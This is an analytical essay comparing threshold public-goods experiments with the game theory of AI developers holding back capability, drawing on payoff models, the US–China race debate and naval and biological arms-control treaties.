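# AI restraint as forgone capability: how holding back differs from paying into a common fund

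## Two ways to cooperate: paying into a pot and holding back

AI restraint means deliberately developing artificial intelligence more slowly than one could. A developer can pause, which means stopping entirely, or pace itself, which means moving only as fast as safety advances. Developing at full speed is called racing. The case for restraint is that advanced AI could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including its developers. One developer cannot remove that danger by slowing down alone, since a rival may build the same system anyway, and a developer that slows down can lose a great deal. Restraint is therefore a problem of cooperation. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked on such problems since about 1950, and experimental economists have tested their answers on people playing for real money.

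In the experiments researchers most often use to study cooperation against a shared catastrophe, players cooperate by paying money into a pot. AI developers would cooperate by choosing not to build a capability, giving up its commercial and military value. How far the experimental results apply to AI depends on what that difference changes.

### The threshold public-goods game

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. In a threshold public-goods game, the group gets the good only if its members' contributions reach a set total. In the versions relevant here, the good is avoiding a loss. Each player starts with a sum of money, the endowment, and decides in one or more rounds how much of it to pay into a common account, without knowing what the others are choosing in that round. If the account reaches the target by the end, all players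 keep the money they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing most or all of that money, and nobody gets a contribution back.

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) set up the best-known version in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Students played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared pot each round. The target was €120, which a group would reach exactly if everyone paid €2 every round and kept €20. If a group missed the target, a random draw decided whether its members lost the rest of their money. The chance of losing it was 90% for ten groups, 50% for ten and 10% for ten. Five of the ten groups at 90% reached the target, one of the ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

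Some of those failures were sensible. At a 10% risk, members of a group that pays nothing keep an average of €36 each, compared with €20 in a group that pays the full amount. At 50%, the two averages are equal. The students had much to gain by cooperating only at 90%, where paying nothing leaves an average of €4. Half the groups still fell short at that risk, though by small margins.

A player can do well by paying little and letting the others make up the difference. The Max Planck Society, in *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), describes a newer run of the game by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, in which some groups also suffered smaller losses along the way. In this and other studies, around 40% of participants contributed very little and gambled, often successfully, that fear of the shared loss would make the rest pay more. As long as the target is within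 reach, the cooperative players do best to close the gap, even though this rewards the free riders.

### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg let players communicate and varied what they knew. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the pool held too few chips, each member lost €15, which a separate reserve of €20 could cover. The group played for money only once, after five practice rounds with changing partners. Before buying chips, every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

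One hundred students played each of four versions. In the first, the threshold was 150 chips and everyone knew it. In the second, the threshold was still 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15 and the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. It was chosen by spinning a wheel after the players had contributed. The fourth combined both kinds of uncertainty.

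| Version | Mean proposal for the group (chips) | Mean group contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the loss would be made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one person contributed far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, most players broke their pledges (82% in the third version, 75% in the fourth), and groups proposed more than those with a known threshold but contributed about half as much. Only four of those twenty groups contributed enough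 to have any chance of avoiding the loss, none better than 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

A little uncertainty about the threshold is enough to cause most of the drop in cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg later narrowed the range step by step, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, and four of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. Players in these games chose only once, so they could not learn from one another's behaviour. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the test with 240 people in Milinski's ten-round format, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. With a known target of $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the target could lie anywhere between $0 and $240, 30% of groups paid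 in $120 or more. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $108–$132 raised the share to 70%, but with ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to chance.

The finding that fear of a shared disaster can keep a group cooperating thus depends on a demanding condition. Nobody has located a level of AI capability at which disaster follows, so if any of these versions resembles the AI case, it is one in which cooperation collapsed.

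### Temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff

A known threshold works because of what happens to a player who lets the others down. Game theorists analyse that choice with four payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out for two players who can each cooperate or defect (refuse to cooperate). If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S.

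The same letters can describe a larger group if the other members all do the same thing. That is a simplification, since real groups usually split, but it shows why Barrett and Dannenberg's two kinds of game went such different ways. With the threshold known to be 150, let cooperating mean buying 15 chips and defecting mean buying none. One player's result in euros, leaving the reserve aside, is then:

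| Threshold known | The other nine cooperate | The other nine defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 12.50 | S = −9.25 |
| Player defects | T = 2.75 | P = −4.00 |

Defecting alone from a cooperative group leaves a player worse off. When everyone cooperates, each player spends €6 of their €11 and collects €7.50 from the pool of 150 chips. A lone defector keeps all €11 and collects €6.75 from the others' 135 chips, but 135 chips miss the threshold, so the €15 is lost.

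This ordering, R > T > P > S, makes the game a stag hunt. Oye (1985) explains the name in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Hunters surround a stag, and all of them eat well if they all hold their places. If one chases a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the deserter eats lightly and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to the rabbit and deserts only for fear that someone else is about to, which is why talk helps so much. A pledge is believable because the person who makes it benefits from keeping it, provided the others keep theirs.

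With the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, only 200 chips make the group safe for certain. Cooperating now means buying all 20 chips, and the payoffs are averages over the possible thresholds:

| Threshold between 100 and 200 | The other nine cooperate | The other nine defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 10 | S = −14 |
| Player defects | T = 17 | P = −4 |

A lone defector leaves 180 chips in the pool, which raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 20%. This costs the defector €3 on average but saves €11, so defecting is the better choice. It is also better when the others defect, since losing €4 is better than losing €14. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but if all ten defect, they each lose €4 when they could each have had €10. In the original story, two prisoners questioned separately each gain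 by confessing, but together they do worse than if both had kept silent. Pledges to cooperate are not very credible here, because anyone who makes one gains by breaking it.

A third possibility appears in Milinski's groups with a 10% risk. Let cooperating mean paying €20 over the whole game and defecting mean paying nothing:

| 10% risk of losing the rest | The other five cooperate | The other five defect |
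|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 20 | S = 18 |
| Player defects | T = 36 | P = 36 |

If everyone's payoff from joint defection (P) is larger than their payoff from joint cooperation (R), the game is a deadlock. Oye's example is an arms race in which both the United States and the Soviet Union would rather race than accept arms control. Diplomacy can achieve nothing in that case, and he advises anyone puzzled by a failure to cooperate to check first whether the parties had any common interest.

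Two comparisons are therefore enough to sort these games, as long as a player prefers joint defection to cooperating alone. If P exceeds R, the game is a deadlock. If R exceeds P, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when T exceeds R and a stag hunt when T is below R. Outside parties can sometimes move a game from one class to another. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out cost more than free riding could bring in and turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

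### What the cooperator gives up

Economists distinguish the money spent on a choice from its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative it rules out. Someone who leaves a job for a year of study pays the fees and also gives up a year's salary, which is the opportunity cost.

The distinction between paying in and holding back hardly matters to a student in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory. A player who spends €6 on chips takes €6 less out of the account and gives up nothing else. A developer that holds back pays out little or nothing, and may even save on computing power. Its sacrifice is forgone capability, meaning the system it could have built and the sales or military advantage that would have come with it.

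The experimenters also give every player the same endowment, which limits what anyone can give up and lets everyone know exactly what cooperating costs. An AI developer would have to guess these amounts, because the value of a system that does not exist yet is a forecast, which differs from one developer to the next and may change with what rivals do. Some writers conclude that holding back is harder to sustain than paying, while others answer that cutting emissions, which the climate games stand for, is itself a form of holding back. Barrett and Dannenberg, whose instructions did not mention the climate, suggest that their results apply equally to fishing quotas and limits on antibiotic use, where cooperation means taking less.

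Because every euro in the pot counts the same, the cooperative players in Milinski's games could make up for those who paid little. Restraint may not work this way. If a single dangerous system would be enough to cause a disaster, no developer can make up for a rival's decision to build it, however much it gives up. Avoiding the disaster would then require every developer to hold back.

### An early model of cooperation in AI

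In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) applied the contribution game to AI. They wanted to know when researchers would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting. In their game, researchers cooperate by following the guideline and defect by ignoring it.

Every individual starts with an endowment, b. Five quantities determine the game: the size of the group, N; the fraction of the group that must cooperate for the agreement to succeed, p\*; the share of the endowment that a cooperator gives up, c; the risk of bad consequences if the agreement fails, r; and the share of the endowment that everyone would then lose, m. The values of r and m are the players' perceptions, which may be far from the truth.

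Suppose a group of ten needs five cooperators, cooperating costs a tenth of an endowment of 100, and failure brings a 50% risk of losing everything. The average payoffs are:

| | At least five cooperate | Fewer than five cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b(1 − c) = 90 | b(1 − rm − c) = 40 |
| Defector | b = 100 | b(1 − rm) = 50 |

In either column the defector is better off by 10, the cost of cooperating. Cooperating is better only for someone whose choice moves the whole group from one column to the other, and only if rm is greater than c, meaning that the expected loss from failure exceeds the cost of helping to prevent it. For example, when exactly four others cooperate, a fifth person gets 90 by cooperating and 50 by defecting.

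LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 that forms groups of up to twenty, without assuming that people calculate in this way. At each step, one individual compares payoffs with another picked at random, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the first is to copy them. Occasionally someone switches at random. Cooperation spread most easily when it cost little, when the product of risk and loss was large and when groups were small. Group size matters because a person acting alone decides the outcome, whereas in a very large group one choice changes almost nothing, and defectors come out ahead because they have saved the cost. Even a cost of 1% of the endowment did not guarantee success. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with modest agreements among small groups, such as single laboratories or professional bodies, and present their results as tentative hypotheses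 that need evidence from elsewhere.

That advice suits a code of conduct better than it suits a danger that one laboratory outside the group could create for all the rest. For such a danger, p\* would have to be 1. The simulations suggest that cooperation becomes less likely as p\* rises, and that with very demanding thresholds a population may almost never reach a cooperative state and stay there. Yet the payoffs create no free-riding problem in a group that needs every member, because whoever drops out brings on the loss. If rm is greater than c, the game is a stag hunt. The difficulty is getting everyone to start together, which individuals who only copy their neighbours cannot arrange. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could talk first, and they nearly always managed it when the threshold was known. The low rates of cooperation in the simulations under demanding thresholds may therefore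 be due in good part to the lack of negotiation.

Their treatment of cost is a harder limitation to get around. LaCroix and Mohseni note that c can stand for an opportunity cost, such as the income from a lucrative project that a laboratory refuses on principle. In their equations, though, c is a fixed share of an endowment that everyone already holds, and that share stays the same whether or not the rest of the group cooperates. They give a defence contract for autonomous weapons as one example of what tempts people to break an ethics agreement, and that contract might well be worth more to a laboratory if no other were willing to sign it.

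## The argument that holding back is harder to sustain than paying

People who doubt that AI restraint can last believe that holding back gives each party a stronger reason to defect than paying into a common fund does. A contract that is worth more to whoever defects is a small example. If this view is right, success with payments, whether in an experiment or in climate policy, is poor evidence about whether AI restraint can last.

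Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much-cited version of this case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He considers it fanciful to expect a safety treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each side would want to resume development secretly or suddenly despite the agreement, and would fear that the other was about to. He thinks no agreement is likely to survive these pressures while the race is close. He seems unimpressed by the record of climate treaties, which he thinks seem a "dramatically easier problem".

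### "If we stop, they will not"

The most common form of the argument is about a country that stops alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025).

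James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, replied that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote this reply to dispute it, and they place Wu's announcement shortly after the Statement. But the Statement appeared on 22 October, and NBC News had covered Alibaba's plans on 4 October, according to a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). Wu's plans are therefore good evidence that a large Chinese company wanted superintelligence before this call for a ban, but weaker evidence of what the company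 or the Chinese government would do if the United States accepted one.

Many others make this argument. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law against superintelligence, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, objected that China would not stop just because the United States did (ITIF (2026)). Later that month Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the industry to slow down. President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. His former AI adviser David Sacks had already warned that overregulation could erase a US lead of only six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The argument also has support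 on the centre left. In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, Sexton (2025) of the think tank Third Way wrote that building superintelligence is risky but letting China build it first is riskier.

These people are comparing two of the four payoffs, the punishment (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). If the rival is going to race, it is better to race too, because P is larger than S. That holds in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a deadlock alike, so it is a good objection to stopping alone but doesn't settle whether to stop together. AEI takes no institutional positions, as its fellow Chris Miller noted in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), and it has published both sides of this debate. Hal Brands, another of its scholars, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that the United States could pause or pace itself if it got serious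 about securing the same restraint from China.

To rule out a joint halt, one has to argue either that both sides would rather race than stop together (P exceeds R) or that each would cheat a partner who kept its word (T exceeds R). Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the second claim about China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that Beijing favours AI agreements because it is behind and because it expects American courts to enforce the rules while Chinese officials ignore them. An earlier AEI article against a pause cites as precedent the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons in breach of a treaty.

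Others doubt that China is so set on racing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects warnings from Chinese experts. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and signed a call to pause the largest AI experiments. MIRI itself wants a halt, and a scientist's speech does not commit a government, but the warning is some evidence that fear of AI is not confined to the West. There is mistrust on the Chinese side too. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who see both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals as ways of containing China. If Beijing reads an offer of restraint as an attempt to freeze the American lead, it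 has little reason to believe the offer.

China may also get more blame than it deserves. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks AI companies face the fiercest pressure from one another, though they often say that Chinese competition leaves them no choice. To the extent that she is right, the first rivals who "will not stop" are American companies, which an American law could bind.

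### What adds to the temptation

In a contribution game, a defector gains at most the contribution it keeps. A developer that defects gains whatever the new system is worth, with no fixed limit. Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from such a system to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would compress decades of military progress into a few years. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

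He is arguing by analogy, and he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wants a large American lead over China but makes more modest claims about what that lead would bring. Its *2028* (2026) describes the rivalry as a contest with no finish line, in which a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by putting them to use faster. On that view, a defector gains a good deal but does not win outright.

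The defector's lead also harms whoever held back. A student who pays nothing in a climate game raises the risk for everyone but takes nothing out of the other players' accounts. A state or company that develops AI while its rivals hold back may take their customers or gain the power to coerce them. Dodge and Hochberg think this is decisive, because states care about their relative standing and will undermine any rule that stops them from improving it.

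Roussel and colleagues quantify this harm in a model of two states. A state that builds superintelligence first and safely gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore does as well as the winner if W is 0 and gets nothing if W is 1. Each state either races or "pauses", which in this model means developing with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win. A racing state that wins causes a disaster 15% of the time. In one of their settings, two equally capable states have even chances if both pause, but a state that races against a pausing one wins about 82% of the time. By their formula, if W is 1, neither state would break a mutual pause as long as each thinks a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This threshold rises with W, and at a W of 0.7 it is only 0.8.

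The value a developer gives up by holding back can also grow over time, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In Milinski's game, the cost of doing one's part could not rise. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if China's access to chips and American models were more tightly limited. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the limits it recommends, but that does not affect whether the advantage compounds. Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI does the research, systems could go from roughly matching people to far surpassing them within a few months. If an agreement stops companies from training new models while factories go on making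 chips, a defector can also move faster after a long pause than after a short one.

In the climate games, a higher risk left the cost of contributing unchanged. With AI, the gain forgone by holding back tends to rise with the danger, because anyone who expects more powerful systems has more to fear from them and more to gain from owning them. The blogger Scott Alexander acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the more important AI is, the more it matters who gets it first. But he concludes that safety rules would cost too little to affect the race. His argument supports modest pacing but not a long pause, which would give up much more capability than safety rules would.

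Restraint also has to be chosen again every day, because past restraint doesn't add up toward a target. If everyone in one of Milinski's groups facing the 90% risk contributes €2 a round, the group has paid in €108 after nine rounds and each student has €22 left. Paying the last €2 secures the remaining €20, while keeping it leaves an average of only €2.20. At the start, each student had to give up €20 to protect €20. By the last round, each has to give up only €2 to protect the same amount, so the money already in the pot makes it easier to carry on. A developer that has held back for nine months has no such progress behind it, and may be more tempted in the tenth month than in the first.

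Aschenbrenner notes that under nuclear arms control in the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by the other could not overwhelm it. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would lack that protection if a few months' lead were decisive. Cooperators would still have some protection, because a developer that learns a rival has broken the agreement can resume its own work, whereas a contributor to a common fund cannot take its money back. How much the developer has lost by then depends on how soon it finds out.

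Finally, AI restraint produces no total to count. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could add up their chips afterwards and see exactly how far short they had fallen. Dodge and Hochberg argue that what matters in AI, such as computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and engineers' skill, is poorly suited to inspections or ceilings. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory. Dodge and Hochberg say that Claude largely wrote the section that contains this passage and that they edited it.

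The point is strong for uses of AI but weaker for chips. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls, which work only if someone can keep track of where the hardware goes. They cite three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and eleven Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. Chips can be counted, though those cases show that governments do it badly.

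### The two games side by side

A small example can separate some of these effects. In the contribution game, two players start with 40 each, and each must pay 20. If either does not pay, disaster strikes with probability p and both lose everything they have left. In the restraint game, each player starts with 20. Developing adds 20, and a player that develops alone also takes 15 from its rival. If either player develops, disaster strikes with probability p and both lose everything. For simplicity, the risk is the same whether one player develops or both do.

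In both games, a player who cooperates gives up 20 and ends up with 20 if the other player cooperates too. The last column shows the restraint game after the value of developing has grown from 20 to 60. The payoffs are averages that allow for the risk of disaster.

| | Contribution game | Restraint game | Restraint game, after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Player defects alone (T) | (1 − p) × 40 | (1 − p) × 55 | (1 − p) × 95 |
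| Player cooperates alone (S) | (1 − p) × 20 | (1 − p) × 5 | (1 − p) × 5 |
| Both defect (P) | (1 − p) × 40 | (1 − p) × 40 | (1 − p) × 80 |
| Defecting on a cooperator pays if p is below | 50% | about 64% | about 79% |
| Both prefer joint defection if p is below | 50% | 50% | 75% |

In the contribution game, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator when (1 − p) × 40 exceeds 20, which means p is below 50%. Below that same threshold, both players are better off if neither pays. Cooperation therefore holds whenever it makes both players better off, provided each trusts the other. In the restraint game, a lone developer ends up with 55 if it escapes disaster, so it gains by defecting when (1 − p) × 55 exceeds 20, which means p is below about 64%. When p is between 50% and 64%, both players would be better off holding back together, but each gains by defecting.

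At a 60% risk, the three versions fall into three different classes:

| At p = 60% | R | T | S | P | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 20 | 16 | 8 | 16 | Stag hunt |
| Restraint | 20 | 22 | 2 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Restraint, after growth | 20 | 38 | 2 | 32 | Deadlock |

Growth in the value of developing undermines restraint mainly by ending the parties' common interest in it. When that value reaches 60, the risk below which a party gains by defecting on a cooperator rises to about 79%, but the risk below which both would rather race rises even more, from 50% to 75%. Suppose the parties agree to hold back when the risk is 70%. At first, a defector would average 16.5, less than the 20 it gets by keeping its word, so the agreement can hold. After growth, a defector would average 28.5, and even if both developed they would average 24 each, so neither would still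 want the agreement.

The cooperator's loss differs as well. If the other player defects and no disaster follows, a contributor has 20 and the defector has 40, while a player that held back has 5 and its rival has 55. Had the cooperator defected too, it would have had 40 in either game, so it loses 20 by cooperating in the contribution game and 35 in the restraint game. The difference matters even when defecting against a cooperator would not be profitable. At a 70% risk of disaster, before any growth, a player in the contribution game does better to cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 43% likely to cooperate. In the restraint game, that threshold is 75%.

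These differences come from the harm to the rival and the growth in value. If the lone developer took nothing from its rival and the value stayed at 20, every payoff in the two games would be identical, because forgoing 20 leaves a player in the same position as paying 20. The size of the gain alone does not separate the games either. An experimenter could ask for 60 out of an endowment of 80, and defecting would then be worthwhile below 75%, as it would in the restraint game after growth if the developer took nothing. However, an experimenter's endowment does not grow while the players are deciding.

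Each player in the example decides once, so it leaves out the effect of having to choose restraint again every day. Both players also know the rules and the exact value of p, so it leaves out the effect of having no pot to count. It holds p constant while the value of developing triples, although a more valuable system could well be more dangerous. It also assumes that players lose no more than their holdings in a disaster, as was true for the students. A player who thought disaster far worse than losing everything it owned would hold back at lower risks than those in the example.

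## What AI restraint shares with arms control

Much of the difference between the contribution game and the restraint game came from the harm that a lone developer does to its rival. States have long faced the same problem with weapons, and some writers treat an agreement to hold back AI as a form of arms control. The comparison helps explain why rivals struggle to agree on limits that would make both safer. But it understates what an AI developer would give up by holding back, because most weapons earn their owners nothing.

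### Cooperation between potential enemies

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the classic account of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to the political scientist Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, they defined it by the interest that even potential enemies share in cooperating over their military forces. Jervis recalls that this seemed strange in the late 1950s, when most people thought of military policy and disarmament as separate or even opposed, and anyone who spoke of interests shared with the Soviet Union risked sounding soft on communism.

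In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: avoiding a war that neither side wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one comes. Reducing the number of weapons is not among these aims, and in *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling thought it unclear whether arms control would always lower the level of armament. Larsen and Wirtz (2009) point out in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* that states might even agree to increase some weapons if that made a crisis less likely to end in war.

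These aims carry over to AI fairly well if an AI disaster takes the place of the unwanted war. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Schelling and Halperin's definition and models a pause in which two leading AI powers stop advancing their systems but continue safety research. Under the paper's assumptions, both countries benefit because development costs and the risk of catastrophe both fall, and neither loses ground to the other. Each could still gain by advancing in secret, so without monitoring the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

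### The security dilemma

Agreement is hard even between states that only want to be safe. No world government protects them, so they arm, and much of what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with Britain before the First World War. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that could do that could also raid any coast and cut other countries off from their colonies. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He overlooked the threat to Germany's colonies and trade, which the Germans knew Britain could seize in any quarrel.

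Much of a weapon's value depends on what the other side has. If two rivals each build ten more battleships, neither is much safer and both have paid for the ships. A treaty denies each member the relative power it would have gained by building while the others did not. If all the members hold back in proportion, they give up little. That makes it possible for enemies to agree, but it also makes them argue bitterly about the proportions.

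Jervis analyses the dilemma with the four payoffs and thinks fear of the sucker's payoff (S) is its main driver. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while one that could not has to react to the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

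People disagree about AI in much the same way. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or so could be decisive, even against a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, would not let a state reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear force in a first strike or give it a perfect defence. In his view, even a state far ahead could therefore not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the sucker's payoff is much less frightening than Aschenbrenner believes, and an agreement would be easier to keep. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are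 right.

The security dilemma almost disappears when the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would use to attack. A country that relied on fixed forts and a small army to man them would pose little threat to its neighbours. AI is close to the opposite case, because a model that finds flaws in a government's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's.

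### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States and Japan were building large fleets, mainly with each other in mind, and Britain feared falling behind both. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with an offer that surprised the assembled admirals. Under the plan set out in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the United States would scrap many older ships and all 15 of the capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) it was building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain and Japan would also make cuts, and nobody would start a new capital ship for at least ten years. Together the three navies would give up almost 1.9 million tons of ships built, begun or planned. Hughes argued that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone.

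Five countries signed a treaty in February 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these limits:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
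| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The final terms were a little softer than Hughes's offer. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had nearly finished, so the treaty also let the United States complete two ships and Britain build two new ones.

Japan's naval leaders were willing to abandon most of their building programme, but they wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one, and they got 60%. They thought the difference would decide whether an American attack could succeed. In 1930, when the two countries were arguing over the same ratio for heavy cruisers, a Japanese spokesman said that the last ten points made it possible for the United States to attack. In return for accepting the lower ratio in 1922, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain, which it also made itself, to build no new fortifications or naval bases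 on many of their Pacific islands. In Jervis's reading, this left the Japanese fleet too small to win far from home and the American fleet without the bases it needed to attack Japan. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, could see the advantage of an agreement that also limited the American navy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Scholars disagree about how much the navies gave up. Bruce Berkowitz, in a study of arms control, argued that domestic politics would have ruled out heavy spending on battleships anyway. If so, the treaty withheld very little. John Maurer rejects this in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. He points out that Britain had already tried holding back alone, cancelling three large warships after the war in the hope that the United States would slow down as well. The Americans kept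 building, and by the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete by building at least eight capital ships. Maurer's argument is stronger, since the United States had already spent heavily on ships that it then broke up.

Much of the competition moved elsewhere. Hughes had wanted to cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the treaty only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8 inches. A race to build cruisers followed. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop it, because Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States to protect a worldwide empire. The two countries and Japan settled the matter in London in 1930, and the parties also gave up their right to start replacement battleships until the end of 1936, as the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.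 The limits on battleships also encouraged navies to work on submarines and aircraft carriers, and the original treaty let each country turn two of the hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. Similarly, if an agreement capped the size of AI training runs, developers would probably put their money into whatever the cap left out.

A country that cheated on battleships stood to gain rather little. Japan would have needed another 52,500 tons to reach 70% of the American limit, which is one and a half ships of the largest size allowed, so two extra battleships might have given its admirals the margin they wanted. But a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, and the other navies could have started building again long before it was ready. Japan instead left openly and legally. The treaty ran to the end of 1936 and allowed any member to withdraw on two years' notice, which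 Japan gave in December 1934. The race in giant warships then resumed. Britain and the United States had kept to the limits longer, and Goldstein and Maurer think the treaty had by then done some harm, because it contributed to the two countries rearming too slowly in the 1930s.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons outright rather than setting ratios, but permits work on the same germs for medicine and protection. It has no routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

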